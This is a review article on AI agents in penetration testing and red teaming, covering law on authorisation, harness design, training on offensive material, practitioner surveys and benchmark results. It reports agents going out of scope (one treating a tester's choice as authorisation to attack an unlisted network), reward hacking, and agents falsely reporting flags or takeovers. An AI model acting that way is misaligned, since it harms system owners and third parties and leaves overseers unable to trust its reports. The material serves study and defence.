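# AI in penetration testing and red teaming, and the risks of training models on offensive security material

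## Penetration testing, red teaming and the ways AI enters them

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a defined set of computer systems to find their weaknesses. The owner of the systems commissions the test and receives a written report of the findings. The testers use much the same tools as criminals do. The *penetration testing* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes assessors who try to defeat a system's security features while "typically working under specific constraints". *CHECK penetration testing*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares the test to a health check at the doctor's.

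Skilled testers are scarce and expensive. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of a comprehensive test at $2,500 to $50,000 and reports that clients limit about 71% of projects to a single week, which gives only a snapshot of a network that keeps changing. Researchers have therefore tried to automate parts of the job with AI models. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found 81 papers on such systems and closely related ones, 2 of them from 2023 and 37 from 2025. Some developers now also train models specifically for attack work. The worry is that this training makes a model more useful to intruders, or less safe in general.

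### Tests, exercises and the red teaming of models

A red team exercise is an authorised simulation of a realistic attacker that also tests whether defenders notice and respond. A penetration test usually works through a list of systems, while a red team exercise targets an organisation. NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes a simulated attempt to compromise "organizational missions and/or business processes". The corresponding NIST security control, which the compliance site ATO Pathways reproduces, allows for deceiving staff by email or telephone as well as for technical attacks. If testers found twenty flaws while the defenders watched every step, that would be a good penetration test, but it would show almost nothing about whether anyone would have caught a real intruder.

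"Red teaming" can also mean testing an AI model itself, by giving it inputs meant to draw out harmful or wrong behaviour. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace both uses of the term to military practice. They criticise the AI version for narrowing to a search for flaws in individual models and neglecting the people and systems around them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teaming should count as a specialised branch of the older security discipline, which has more mature methods. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) lists among these methods the imitation of known adversaries, engagements in several stages and structured reporting. The same model can easily be involved in both activities. A developer may red team it to learn whether it will help with a break-in, and a security firm may then use it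 in a red team exercise against a bank. From here on, "red team" refers to security exercises of this latter kind.

### Authorisation and scope

A penetration tester and a criminal may type the same commands, but the legal difference is that the tester has the system owner's permission. That permission is limited to the scope of the test, which is the set of systems, actions and times that the owner has authorised. PTP (2024), a supplier to the British public sector, settles the scope with the customer beforehand, along with the timing, how secret the test will be, what to do in an emergency, and whether every party has authorised the work.

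In the United States the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, U.S. Code *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*. It punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and obtains information from it as a result. Exceeding access means having permission to use the machine and using it to get or alter information one has no right to. This resembles what testers call going out of scope, but the two don't match exactly. Under the Justice Department's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* charging policy, last updated in May 2022, prosecutors generally bring "exceeds" cases only where code or configuration blocks access to the forbidden area, and rarely where only a contract forbids it. Under the policy, they also decline to prosecute good-faith security research, but it creates no right that a defendant could rely on in court.

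The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access that the person knows is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised unless the person controls it or has consent from someone who does. A company therefore cannot consent on behalf of its suppliers, and a tester who follows a connection from the client's network into someone else's is no longer protected by the contract. A later section of the Act covers anyone who supplies an "article" intending or believing that it will be used to commit such an offence, and "article" includes any program or data in electronic form. On its face, that definition is wide enough to include an AI model's files.

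Researchers who lack the owner's consent have little legal protection in Britain. In May 2026, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* described a planned legal defence that would cover only scans of internet-facing systems, and only when one of about 300 accredited people carried them out personally. The plans left open whether a test run by an AI system would qualify. Liability under both countries' statutes also depends on what a person knew or intended, so the statutes are hard to apply when an AI system goes out of scope without its operator's knowledge.

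A signed contract may not protect testers from arrest. In September 2019, police in Iowa arrested two testers at the Dallas County Courthouse. The state's judicial branch had hired their firm for a red team assessment that included physical entry at five locations, according to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026). The two faced burglary charges until early 2020, after a miscommunication between the court system and local law enforcement, as Security Today reported in *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared* (2020). The county agreed to pay them $600,000 in January 2026, according to Diaz's *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (2026). Similar disputes could arise over network tests, since networks also have overlapping owners.

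### The stages of a test

IEEE's *Penetration Testing* and He and colleagues divide the work in roughly the same way.

- **Planning:** the testers and the owner agree on the scope and put the authorisation in writing.
- **Reconnaissance:** the testers gather information about the target and what it exposes to the outside.
- **Scanning:** they map the systems within scope and look for likely weaknesses.
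- **Exploitation:** they use an exploit, meaning code or input that turns a weakness into unauthorised access or control, to show that the weakness is real.
- **Privilege escalation and lateral movement:** they find out how much more control an intruder could gain from that foothold, and which other systems lie within reach.
- **Reporting:** they document their findings with evidence and recommend repairs.
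- **Clean-up:** they remove the accounts, files and tools they left behind and restore what they changed.

Mistakes during testing can disrupt the organization being tested. Happe and Cito (2026) point out in *Cochise* that an exploit can crash the system it targets and that guessing passwords can lock employees out of their accounts. The effects on the network remain even if an AI system loses its record of having finished a task.

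### Model, harness and agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. He and colleagues describe early experiments in which the model suggested a command, and a person ran it and pasted the result back. An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and reading the results itself. The software that gives the model its tools, memory, instructions and limits is called the harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) describes it as everything around the model, including the way a long conversation is trimmed when it no longer fits in the model's input.

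The choice of harness can change results a good deal. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran GPT-5 on 104 capture-the-flag tasks, practice hacking problems solved by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. They tested it in three general-purpose coding harnesses, each with a budget of $0.75 per task. On the first pass, GPT-5 solved 70 tasks in Codex, 58 in Pi and 57 in OpenCode.

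Some of that spread is due to chance. On a second run, Codex again reached 70, but Pi fell from 58 to 46, a drop as large as the first gap between Pi and Codex. A single run is therefore weak evidence about a harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?*, which studied coding tasks, found that harnesses do affect results, but the same harness can help one model and hinder another.

The harness around a model matters a great deal because it determines what the model can see and do. Peng and colleagues ran 13 penetration-testing frameworks on the same model, then removed the reference library from some of them. One framework's score rose from 42 to 57. In the logs, poorly matched reference material had led agents to pursue the wrong weaknesses.

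A harness can also restrict an agent. Every action passes through it, so it can record each command, block some, or wait for a person's approval. Happe and Cito keep their agent's code and logs on a separate machine outside the target network, where the agent cannot alter them. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) relays a result from an evaluation that OpenAI built after a containment failure in July 2026. The measured tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems could be more than 100 times lower under OpenAI's production harness and instructions than under its research set-up. The figure is the developer's own, covers only that evaluation, and reflects a change in both harness and instructions. Still, it suggests that a safety score, like a capability score, depends on the model and harness together.

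### Using a model, loosening it and training it

Public discussion of "hacking AI" tends to run together three practices that call for different evidence.

The simplest way for a security team to use AI is to put an unmodified general-purpose model into a harness. Such a model already contains a lot of security knowledge, because its training text included textbooks, documentation and vulnerability reports.

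A team may instead run a model with its safeguards reduced. Some safeguards are refusals, the model's trained tendency to decline requests it judges harmful. Others are system-level filters, monitors and account checks, which work whether or not the model refuses. A provider can relax either kind for customers it has vetted, and Happe and Cito observe that providers increasingly control who gets access to what. If a model performs better on attack tasks after its safeguards are reduced, the most likely reason is that it has stopped declining them, and its knowledge may not have changed.

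Training on offensive security material changes the model itself. The material can be text about how attacks work, code, records of solved tasks, or whole practice environments, and specialised cyber models built this way already exist. (The line blurs a little when a provider uses extra training to make a model refuse less. The thing to ask is what the training examples contained.) Developers have several ways to go about it:

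- **Continued pretraining** repeats the model's original schooling on a narrower shelf of books. The model reads large amounts of security text and learns to predict what comes next, and so picks up facts and vocabulary. Nobody shows it how to behave.
- **Fine-tuning** is further training on a narrower set of examples, typically a task paired with a good response. The model learns to imitate them. One small model in the survey by He and colleagues learned from 300 write-ups of solved practice machines.
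- **Reinforcement learning** drops the worked answer. The model tries a task, an automatic check scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well.

He and colleagues see the move from imitation to reward in training as a turning point, since a model that learns from reward can find attack strategies that nobody had written down. Such a model can also engage in reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the task's designers did not intend. If the check looks only for a flag, for example, a model that leaves the permitted area to get it still earns full marks. The survey also notes that capture-the-flag platforms now serve as both exams and training grounds, so a high mark may partly reflect practice on similar questions.

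### Four risks, and what could detect them

The most direct worry is **greater attack capability**, meaning that the training may enable a model to carry out attacks it could not manage before. Detecting this requires comparing the model before and after the training, with the same harness and budget, on tasks that are new to it. Dhakal and colleagues planted a fresh random flag for every run so that memorised flags would not help, though a remembered solution still might. They also warn that their benchmark cannot replace a real test, which involves scoping, many machines and defenders who adapt. Only a trial on a live network can show whether a gain on practice problems carries over to a working organisation.

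Researchers can detect weaker refusals by giving a model the same harmful requests before and after training. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests with which the model complies. The "attack" here is on the model's own safeguards, and the requests may have nothing to do with computers. A model built for security work is supposed to help with authorised attacks, so more compliance with requests on that subject is partly intended. New compliance with requests involving unrelated harms would be stronger evidence of weakened safeguards. Even then, a careful study needs a comparison model given the same amount of further training on harmless material, to show whether the offensive content or the further training itself caused the change.

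Most benchmarks miss **action outside scope** because they record whether the agent got the flag but not where it went. To detect it, researchers need forbidden systems within the agent's reach, a clear statement of the limits, and a full log of the agent's actions. They can build this in a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks that unfold over many steps. The range should run inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching anything else. Investigations of real incidents also help, since one well-documented case proves that an agent can go outside its scope under ordinary working conditions. However, a single case doesn't show how often this happens, and researchers can't attribute the behaviour to training unless someone reruns the same set-up with a model that lacks that training.

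**Spread to attackers** can't be measured in a laboratory, because it depends on what criminals and hostile states obtain and choose to use. The evidence has to come from forensic work on break-ins, threat researchers, and AI providers who look for misuse among their own accounts, and each source is incomplete. Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public), and a criminal who does so on a private machine leaves no trace with the developer. Providers' counts are therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of total misuse. Reports that attackers used AI also seldom show whether specialised training made any difference to them.

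## How AI tools are used in security tests, according to reviews and practitioners

Most penetration testers seem to use AI, though few leave it to work alone. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 167 people with testing experience for *Beyond Automation*, and 159 had used tools built on language models in a test during the previous year. Of those 159, 86.8% had to intervene, and 74.8% checked the output substantially before building on it. More than half mainly used general coding agents such as Claude Code, while only 8.8% relied mainly on a chat window.

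The survey probably overstates AI use among testers worldwide. Respondents volunteered through security communities, 95.8% of responses came from internet addresses in mainland China, and over a third of respondents did not work in a security role. But unlike most figures on the subject, the survey's do not come from a company that sells tests.

### Who decides, who acts and who checks

In the most cautious arrangement, the model assists a human tester, who decides what to try, runs the commands and judges the result. The model explains unfamiliar output or drafts a script. The early text-only systems in the survey by He and colleagues worked this way. A bad suggestion wastes time, but nothing reaches the client's network unless a person sends it.

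A tester can also direct an agent by setting its goal and scope. The agent runs commands and reads the output, while the tester watches, redirects it and checks the findings. How much the tester decides along the way varies a lot. Yu and colleagues asked the 159 users which of four arrangements they mainly worked in and which problems they had most often.

| Arrangement | How tester and model divide the work | Users | Named scope or safety problems |
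|---|---|---|---|
| Local assistance | The tester plans and tests; the model helps with details | 18 | 5.6% |
| Subtask delegation | The tester hands over one task at a time and chooses the next | 27 | 25.9% |
| Joint decision making | Tester and model work out the plan together | 54 | 16.7% |
| Goal-level delegation | The tester sets goal and limits; the model plans and acts under supervision | 60 | 43.3% |

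The percentages are rough. The first group has only 18 people, and respondents could name at most two problems, so a group with fewer technical complaints had more room to mention scope. But the high figure for goal-level delegation fits one respondent's account that the software compresses the record of a session as it gets longer, which can remove the scope limits. The respondent also said that the model sometimes fails to follow the limits even when they are still in the record.

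Testers might still want human supervision even if models improve. Asked to assume that AI could do the whole technical job, 85% of the survey's respondents still wanted a person involved. Their most common reason was control over risk and boundaries, ahead of checking the results.

People are even less involved in continuous testing. The owner sets the scope and rules, and the system then chooses targets, attacks them, does a first check of its results and starts again as the network changes. People mostly come in at the end to review the findings.

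Most public accounts of continuous testing come from companies that sell it or from articles about their products. VanTyler (2026), in *The Growth of Vulnerability Management*, presents the XBOW platform as an alternative to manual tests that go out of date before the report arrives. According to the article, older automated tools generally stop at an unfamiliar login page, while an agent can look for another way forward. The Hacker News' *The Harness Is the Hard Part of Agentic Pentesting* (2026) describes Pentera Apps, a product in which fixed rules control the AI, log its actions and produce scripts that can replay a finding, which helps whoever has to confirm it. The article's title also fits Pentera's commercial interest, since the company sells a harness.

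Other industry sources are more sceptical, but they have interests too. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, warns that agents can mistake an error page for proof of a weakness, or write a convincing demonstration that changes nothing on the target. *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a study by Cobalt, which sells tests by human testers, found a drop of 20 percentage points in the share of organisations relying solely on AI automation for testing.

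None of these accounts can show how many weaknesses a product misses. A customer sees what the system found, and would need a second, independent test of the same network to learn what it missed. Independent evidence is also limited on how many organisations run AI tests with little direction. In the survey by Yu and colleagues, 13.2% of users said they never needed to intervene, but that doesn't mean they were testing continuously.

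### What changes when a tester has an agent

Yu and colleagues also ran a trial, which gives firmer evidence of AI's effects than the survey. They recruited 40 people, paired them by testing experience and randomly gave one member of each pair access to an agent. The agent was Claude Code running a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each person had eight hours to test an identical simulated company network, with one zone open to the outside and three internal networks behind it.

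The testers with the agent averaged 15.3 valid findings, against 5.6 for those without, and did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen of them found a weakness on an internal network, compared with three of the others. The agent working alone produced 22 valid findings, more than the average assisted tester, but never got past the outer zone. This suggests that the people helped with the harder part of the job, getting inside. However, the agent had only one run alone, and seven of the 20 assisted testers didn't get inside either.

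In the recordings, 48.1% of the 1,131 human interventions steered the agent towards a target, method or next step, and 21.5% restricted or stopped it. In one session, the agent reported that it had run out of options. The tester told it to keep looking, and it later got into the internal network. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped.

Relying on one agent may also have narrowed the search. Twelve of the 13 assisted testers who reached the internal networks got in through the same application. Two unassisted testers got in through a gateway that no assisted tester managed to break. The unassisted group made 16 findings that the assisted group missed, 11 of them rated high or critical. A tester working without AI also had the best individual score in the trial.

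The most worrying result is that 15 of the 20 assisted testers went out of scope at least once, compared with two of the 20 unassisted testers. The assisted group made 505 out-of-scope attempts, and the unassisted group made 8. Four people made 87.1% of the 505 attempts, but the difference in how many testers went out of scope remained when the researchers excluded those four and their partners. More activity gives testers more chances to go out of scope, but the assisted group made about sixty times as many out-of-scope attempts while producing less than three times as many findings.

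All the testers who worked with the agent had told it the limits at the start. In one session, the agent offered several next steps, including an attack on a network outside the scope, and the tester chose the attack. The agent treated this choice as authorisation and continued even after noting that the network was not on the original list.

Expert reviewers also had more to check from the assisted group, which produced 411 candidate findings compared with 139 from the other group. They rejected 25.5% of the assisted group's findings and, judging by the totals, about 19% of the other group's. These rates are fairly close, so most of the extra work came from the larger number of findings. However, some errors could have badly misled a client. One report attributed stolen login details to the wrong machine, and another described an account takeover that the agent had never completed.

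All of this comes from one model on one practice network. A different model might stray less, or find a different way in.

### The parts that published systems share

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop of acting and observing that security agents share. The agents differ mainly in how they handle planning, memory, tools and verification.

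Planning means choosing what to do next and keeping track of why. Some systems keep a list of steps. Others build a tree, with a branch for each line of attack, or a graph that shows which steps depend on which.

When the record of a long test no longer fits in the model's input, the system relies on memory: the harness summarises older material or stores notes elsewhere and retrieves them when needed. Peng and colleagues found that how a framework managed its memory was a key factor in its performance, and that adding tools mattered less. When they removed some of one framework's tools, its score stayed about the same, partly because the agent wrote small programs to replace the missing tools.

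Verification is a weak point. In the same experiments, 8 of 13 frameworks reported at least one flag that they had not found, sometimes because other text looked like one. Switching to stronger models did not stop these false reports. On a real network, the equivalent mistake would be to report a break-in that never happened, or to end the test early because of it.

The specialised designs may help less than their builders hoped. Peng and colleagues gave two commercial coding agents only brief instructions, and both outscored most of the purpose-built frameworks. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that many features of these frameworks only made up for weaknesses in older models. In their tests of five systems on web tasks, completion rates ranged from 27% to 39% with GPT-4o and from 40% to 49% with the newer GPT-5.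 The gap between the best and worst systems narrowed only from 12 percentage points to 9, so design still made some difference.

Deng and colleagues read the records of 200 failed runs to find out which problems better models might not solve. They attributed 42% of the failures to missing tools or knowledge, which engineers can supply. In the other 58%, the agent had what it needed but forgot a password it had found earlier, committed too soon to one line of attack, or kept gathering information without using it. This second kind of failure became more common as tasks got longer, and made up 79% of the failures on a five-machine network where a successful attack took five to ten steps.

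### Moving the plan out of the model

Some researchers have responded by moving planning out of the language model. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Code dropped half-finished attempts, repeated work and scanned the same kind of target differently from one session to the next. A language model keeps its plan as text and has to reconstruct the situation from that text at each step, so it becomes more likely to skip or invent steps as the text grows.

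The CHECKMATE system uses a classical planner, a conventional program that works with explicit facts and rules. It keeps a list of what the test has established so far, such as which application a server runs. Each action has conditions that must hold before it can start and effects it is expected to have. The planner works out which actions are possible, the language model picks one, and an agent carries it out. The system then translates the output into new facts, and the cycle repeats.

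Ordinary classical planning assumes complete knowledge of the situation from the start, which a tester never has. For example, a tester can't know what a scan will find until it finishes. Wang and colleagues therefore leave the effects of such actions unspecified and have a language model fill them in once the output arrives.

A comparison of CHECKMATE with existing systems used 120 randomly chosen practice targets, disguised so that a model would not recognise them. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 was the strongest of the existing systems, and CHECKMATE improved on its success rate by over 20%. On 20 targets that both systems could break into, CHECKMATE took 54% less time and cost 53% less, at an average of $0.68 per target. It was also more consistent over repeated runs.

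However, the benchmark is not well suited to testing this claim. Each target imitates a weakness in a single application, so there is little opportunity to move between machines, where a lasting plan should help most. The gain is therefore good evidence that orderly work helps on short tasks, but weaker evidence that it helps across whole networks. Newer models have also overtaken Sonnet 4.5 and may need less help with planning.

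Deng and colleagues think this kind of help will remain useful however capable the model is, because long attacks require choices about where to spend effort. Their system estimates how hard each line of attack will be and abandons the unpromising ones. Adding those estimates cut the rate of planning failures from 58% to 27%. Both teams tested systems they had built themselves, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the comparisons with current models.

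### A review of 111 studies

Five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, found the same weakness across a much larger body of work. To learn which abilities an agent needs to complete an authorised test from start to finish, they searched the preprint server arXiv and two databases of computing research, and systematically reviewed 111 studies that reported experiments, all from 2025 or 2026. Markovic (2026) reports on their review in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*.

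The review divides an attack into seven stages. An agent first gathers information about the target, identifies its machines and services, and then looks for weaknesses in them. The fourth stage, exploit intelligence, covers what testers know about ways to use a weakness. Privilege escalation and lateral movement come next, followed by persistence, which means keeping access over time. Two layers run through all the stages, one for decisions and cooperation between agents and one for evaluating the defence. Because the stages follow an intruder's progress, they leave out the scope agreement and final report that a paying client would expect.

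Agents can often manage a single stage but struggle to carry information into the next one. They lose track of credentials (passwords and keys), sessions (logged-in connections) and routes through the network. An agent may file a password under the wrong machine, or keep using a route that no longer exists. The reviewers trace most failures of lateral movement to an outdated picture of the network. They cite one benchmark, PentestEval, in which only 31% of complete runs succeeded, though a research system called Incalmo did far better in its own laboratory tests.

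The reviewers assembled the proposed framework from the evidence but have not tested it as a working system, so nobody yet knows whether an agent built to this plan would lose less information. Coverage is also uneven, and only five of the 111 studies deal with persistence, too few to support general conclusions about that stage.

Reviews can only report what researchers chose to study. Most of the systems in the survey by He and colleagues ran in simulated labs or on practice challenges. A failure that recurs in such papers is probably real, but the papers don't show how often it would happen on a working network. The reviews are also less independent of one another than they look. They cover many of the same systems, and Gelei Deng, who led the analysis of failed runs, also co-wrote the survey by He and colleagues.

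### Controls for a test run by an agent

Many of the review's recommendations concern what an agent collects or leaves behind. Before the agent tries a credential it has found, the reviewers want a record of where it came from, who owns it, when it expires, which target the agent may try it on and which method of checking it is authorised. An administrator's password found on a server within scope may well also open a supplier's system, where the client cannot authorise testing. The record would also help prevent the agent from trying the password on the wrong machine until the account locks.

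The reviewers also warn against letting the model that carries out an action decide whether it worked. They want a separate check of what actually changed on the target. The false flags that Peng and colleagues recorded and the account takeover that never took place both support this advice. A second language model reading the first one's report would be a weak check, because it could accept the same plausible text.

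After the test, the system should restore every file, service, permission, scheduled task and policy that the agent changed. Testers already have a duty to clean up, but the review recommends that evaluations measure how well an agent does it. It also recommends measuring disruption, including the risk of locked accounts and interrupted services, along with the signals that the defenders' monitoring tools picked up.

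These recommendations are a reasonable response to the failures in the studies, but the review did not test how well they work. Keeping the records also takes effort, and an agent that has filed a password under the wrong machine could write a wrong record too. It therefore seems safer to have the harness keep the records instead of the model.

Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on security agents and concluded that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents whose authority is limited or whose behaviour can be audited. Yu and colleagues recommend checking every action against the list of authorised targets and blocking everything else at the network level. A single instruction can trigger actions against several machines too quickly for a person to review each one. Testers also cannot rely on the model to stay within scope. In one session of Yu and colleagues'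 trial, the agent refused to test networks outside its written authorisation, but out-of-scope actions followed later in the session. A gateway that blocked out-of-scope addresses would have stopped those actions regardless of the model's output.

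## Results on benchmarks and simulated networks

Published success rates for AI agents on attack tasks run from 0% to 100%. Part of the spread comes from the age of the models, since many of the low scores are from 2024 or 2025 systems. Most of the rest comes from differences between the tests, which range from solving a practice puzzle to breaking into one server to taking over a company network.

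### What each kind of test measures

A capture-the-flag task has one right answer, the hidden string, so a program can mark it and the tasks are easy to run in large numbers. Most involve a single machine or file, so they test whether a model has a particular skill, but not whether it can navigate a network.

Scores on these tasks have risen quickly. In 2024, an autonomous agent running GPT-4o failed 16 of the 22 basic tasks in *AutoPenBench* (2024). Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) report in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* that GPT-4 had solved 40 of the 100 tasks in an earlier benchmark, InterCode-CTF. They ran six newer models on the same benchmark, and the median model recovered the flag in 79% of its runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, sorts its tasks into levels from non-expert to expert. No model could complete an expert-level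 task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of the expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

A stage-by-stage benchmark splits a penetration test into stages and scores each one. It can show, for example, that a model finds weaknesses well but chooses badly among them. To make the scores comparable, researchers give the model correct input at the start of every stage. In a real test, the model would have to work from its own earlier output, including any mistakes.

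Exploit benchmarks tell the agent about a known flaw, which it has to turn into a working attack. ExploitBench has 41 such tasks, all on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 32% without once managing to run code of its choice on the target, so the score evidently includes partial credit. The most capable models in the same comparison ran code of their choice on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. ExploitGym is a harder test of whether agents can turn vulnerabilities into real attacks.

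An agent's success depends heavily on what it knows at the start. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) cites an early experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of recently published flaws when it had their descriptions, and 7% when it didn't. A high score on an exploit benchmark that supplies descriptions is therefore weak evidence that the model could have found the flaws itself.

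A cyber range is the closest of these designs to a full attack. The agent has to explore a simulated network, choose targets, carry passwords and access from one machine to the next, and recover when something fails. Ranges take a lot of expert work to build, and AISI needed five months to design, build and secure its hardest one. As a result, there are few ranges, and researchers usually run each model on them only about ten times.

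### Why strong stages can make weak chains

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divided a penetration test into six stages: collecting information, gathering possible weaknesses, filtering out those that don't apply, deciding what to attack next, writing an exploit, and revising it after a failure. Security experts built 12 vulnerable web scenarios and wrote reference answers for the benchmark's 346 tasks. Conventional tools handled the first stage, so the models were tested only on the other five. The nine models averaged about 0.25 out of 1 both for deciding what to attack and for writing exploits.

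The team also ran complete tests, in which PentestGPT, originally an assistant for human testers, succeeded 39% of the time when a person carried out its commands and 31% when the process was automated. Two fully autonomous systems, VulnBot and PentestAgent, succeeded in 6% and 3% of tests. The nine models used ranged from GPT-3.5-turbo to 2025 models such as Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1. The 31% success rate therefore reflects the technology at the time, and current models may do better.

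Simple arithmetic explains part of the difficulty with complete tests. Suppose a test has seven stages and an agent gets through each one 85% of the time. If the stages are independent, the chance of getting through all seven is

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.85⁷ ≈ 0.32.

So an agent that looks dependable at every stage would still fail about two-thirds of tests. To complete 85% of tests, it would need to complete each stage about 97.7% of the time.

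Multiplying the seven 85% rates to get 32% assumes that the stages are independent, which real stages probably aren't. The multiplication would be exact if researchers measured each rate only in runs that had already passed all the earlier stages. But when they measure each stage from a clean start, the rates don't show whether the failures fall on the same networks. If the agent fails on the same 15% of networks at every stage, it will complete the other 85%. If the failures overlap as little as possible, it may not complete any.

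Agents can do worse on a full attack chain than their scores on individual stages suggest. For example, an agent that overlooks a service during reconnaissance can't attack it later, however good it is at writing exploits. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) gives agents the correct reconnaissance results before testing them on exploitation across 70 web targets, so that early mistakes don't hide their later skills.

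Agents are more likely to complete a chain of stages if they can retry the ones they fail. If the agent in the example gets a second, equally good attempt at each stage, its success rate per stage rises from 85% to almost 98%, and its chance of completing all seven rises from 32% to about 85%. This may be one reason agents get much further when researchers let them work longer.

PentestEval's results also show why multiplying stage scores can mislead. Two stages at 0.25 would alone bring the overall rate down to about 6%, yet the best automated pipeline reached 31%. The stage scores are averages over nine models and measure how well answers match those of experts. A complete test allows several attempts, and the agent needs only one route that works.

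Newer models still do better on single tasks than on chains of tasks. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, succeeded on nearly all the narrow, self-contained tasks in its tests but on only 59% of scenarios with several stages. That gap is much smaller than one might expect from PentestEval's figures, and 59% is nearly twice PentestEval's best automated result, although the two sets of scenarios are not comparable in difficulty.

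### Incalmo and the value of a separate planner

A system can also reduce the number of steps the model has to get right. For *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built MHBench, a set of 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. Some of the networks are based on reports of real attacks, including the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. They then tried existing attack systems on ten of the networks and studied the failures. The systems pursued irrelevant tasks, got commands wrong and lost track of what they had gained, and the growing session record made everything harder.

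In Incalmo, the language model chooses a broad task, such as scanning a network or gaining access to a particular machine, and a specialised task agent carries it out with established security tools, so the model never has to write the low-level commands. Other parts of the system keep a record of the network and maintain access to machines already under control. The model uses this record to choose the next task, much as the planner in CHECKMATE relies on an explicit list of facts.

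Incalmo obtained a critical asset (an important machine or data) in 37 of the 40 networks. The best existing system, which ran the same model (Claude Sonnet 4) with expert-written instructions, did so in 3. Incalmo's successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15 each in model fees. Incalmo also worked in most of the networks with smaller models such as Claude Haiku 3.5, so the system's design mattered more than the model's size in this experiment.

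The 37 successes need careful interpretation, though. An attack counts as a success if it obtains even one of a network's critical assets. The team measured the reliability of individual attempts separately. All the networks contained publicly known vulnerabilities, and the same researchers built both Incalmo and the benchmark. Independent testing would help, because He and colleagues found that some systems score above 70% on benchmarks made for them but below 30% on shared ones.

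The comparison is also old by now. Singer and colleagues couldn't test GPT-5 because the safeguards on OpenAI's public service stopped it from carrying out attacks. A current model might close much of the gap without Incalmo. Separating the plan from its execution might still make a strong model cheaper to run or more reliable, but nobody seems to have published that comparison on MHBench.

### Targets with no directions

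In June 2026, researchers published a test of 19 models on 300 servers (Tech Times, *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test*, 2026). The agents received ordinary security tools but no information about the targets. The easier servers each ran one vulnerable service and one secure service, while the harder ones had three secure services as distractions. Agents had to work out which service to attack before trying to break in. Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%, and models with better general abilities tended to do better.

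This is a fairer test of independent work than an exploit benchmark, but every server had a way in. The result therefore doesn't measure how an agent behaves on a secure server, where it should report finding nothing. Breaking into one server also doesn't involve moving through a network or avoiding detection. The 69.3% is not an estimate of the share of real companies that an agent could breach.

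FrontierCyber, one of Irregular's sets of tasks, uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. An agent receives an objective that Irregular can check and has to work out how to reach it. GPT-6 Astra completed 86 of the 226 tasks, or 38%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, completed 34, or 15%. Astra completed 63% of the easy tasks and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for Sol. Since Sol did no better on the easy tasks than on the medium ones, the labels may reflect difficulty for humans better than difficulty for a model.

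GPT-6 Astra solved none of the tasks in Elite, FrontierCyber's top category, and had no success against fully hardened targets. The benchmark can therefore still measure further improvement, unlike many other tests.

Results on planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* covers an evaluation by the consulting firm Booz Allen in which every model scored near the maximum on a planted flaw, but all nine frontier models scored zero on a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. The zero scores come from one flaw in one library, and more recent models have done better on this kind of problem. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* reports that GPT-6 Astra found two previously unknown vulnerabilities during OpenAI's own testing and used them in an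 attack.

### The AI Security Institute's ranges

AISI has run successive models on the same ranges, so its results are the clearest public record of progress on long attacks. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each doubling of the computing power spent during the attack added about the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau. A model's score on a simulated network therefore depends on how much computing power it is allowed to use. AISI has since allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt and expects that models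 would get further with more.

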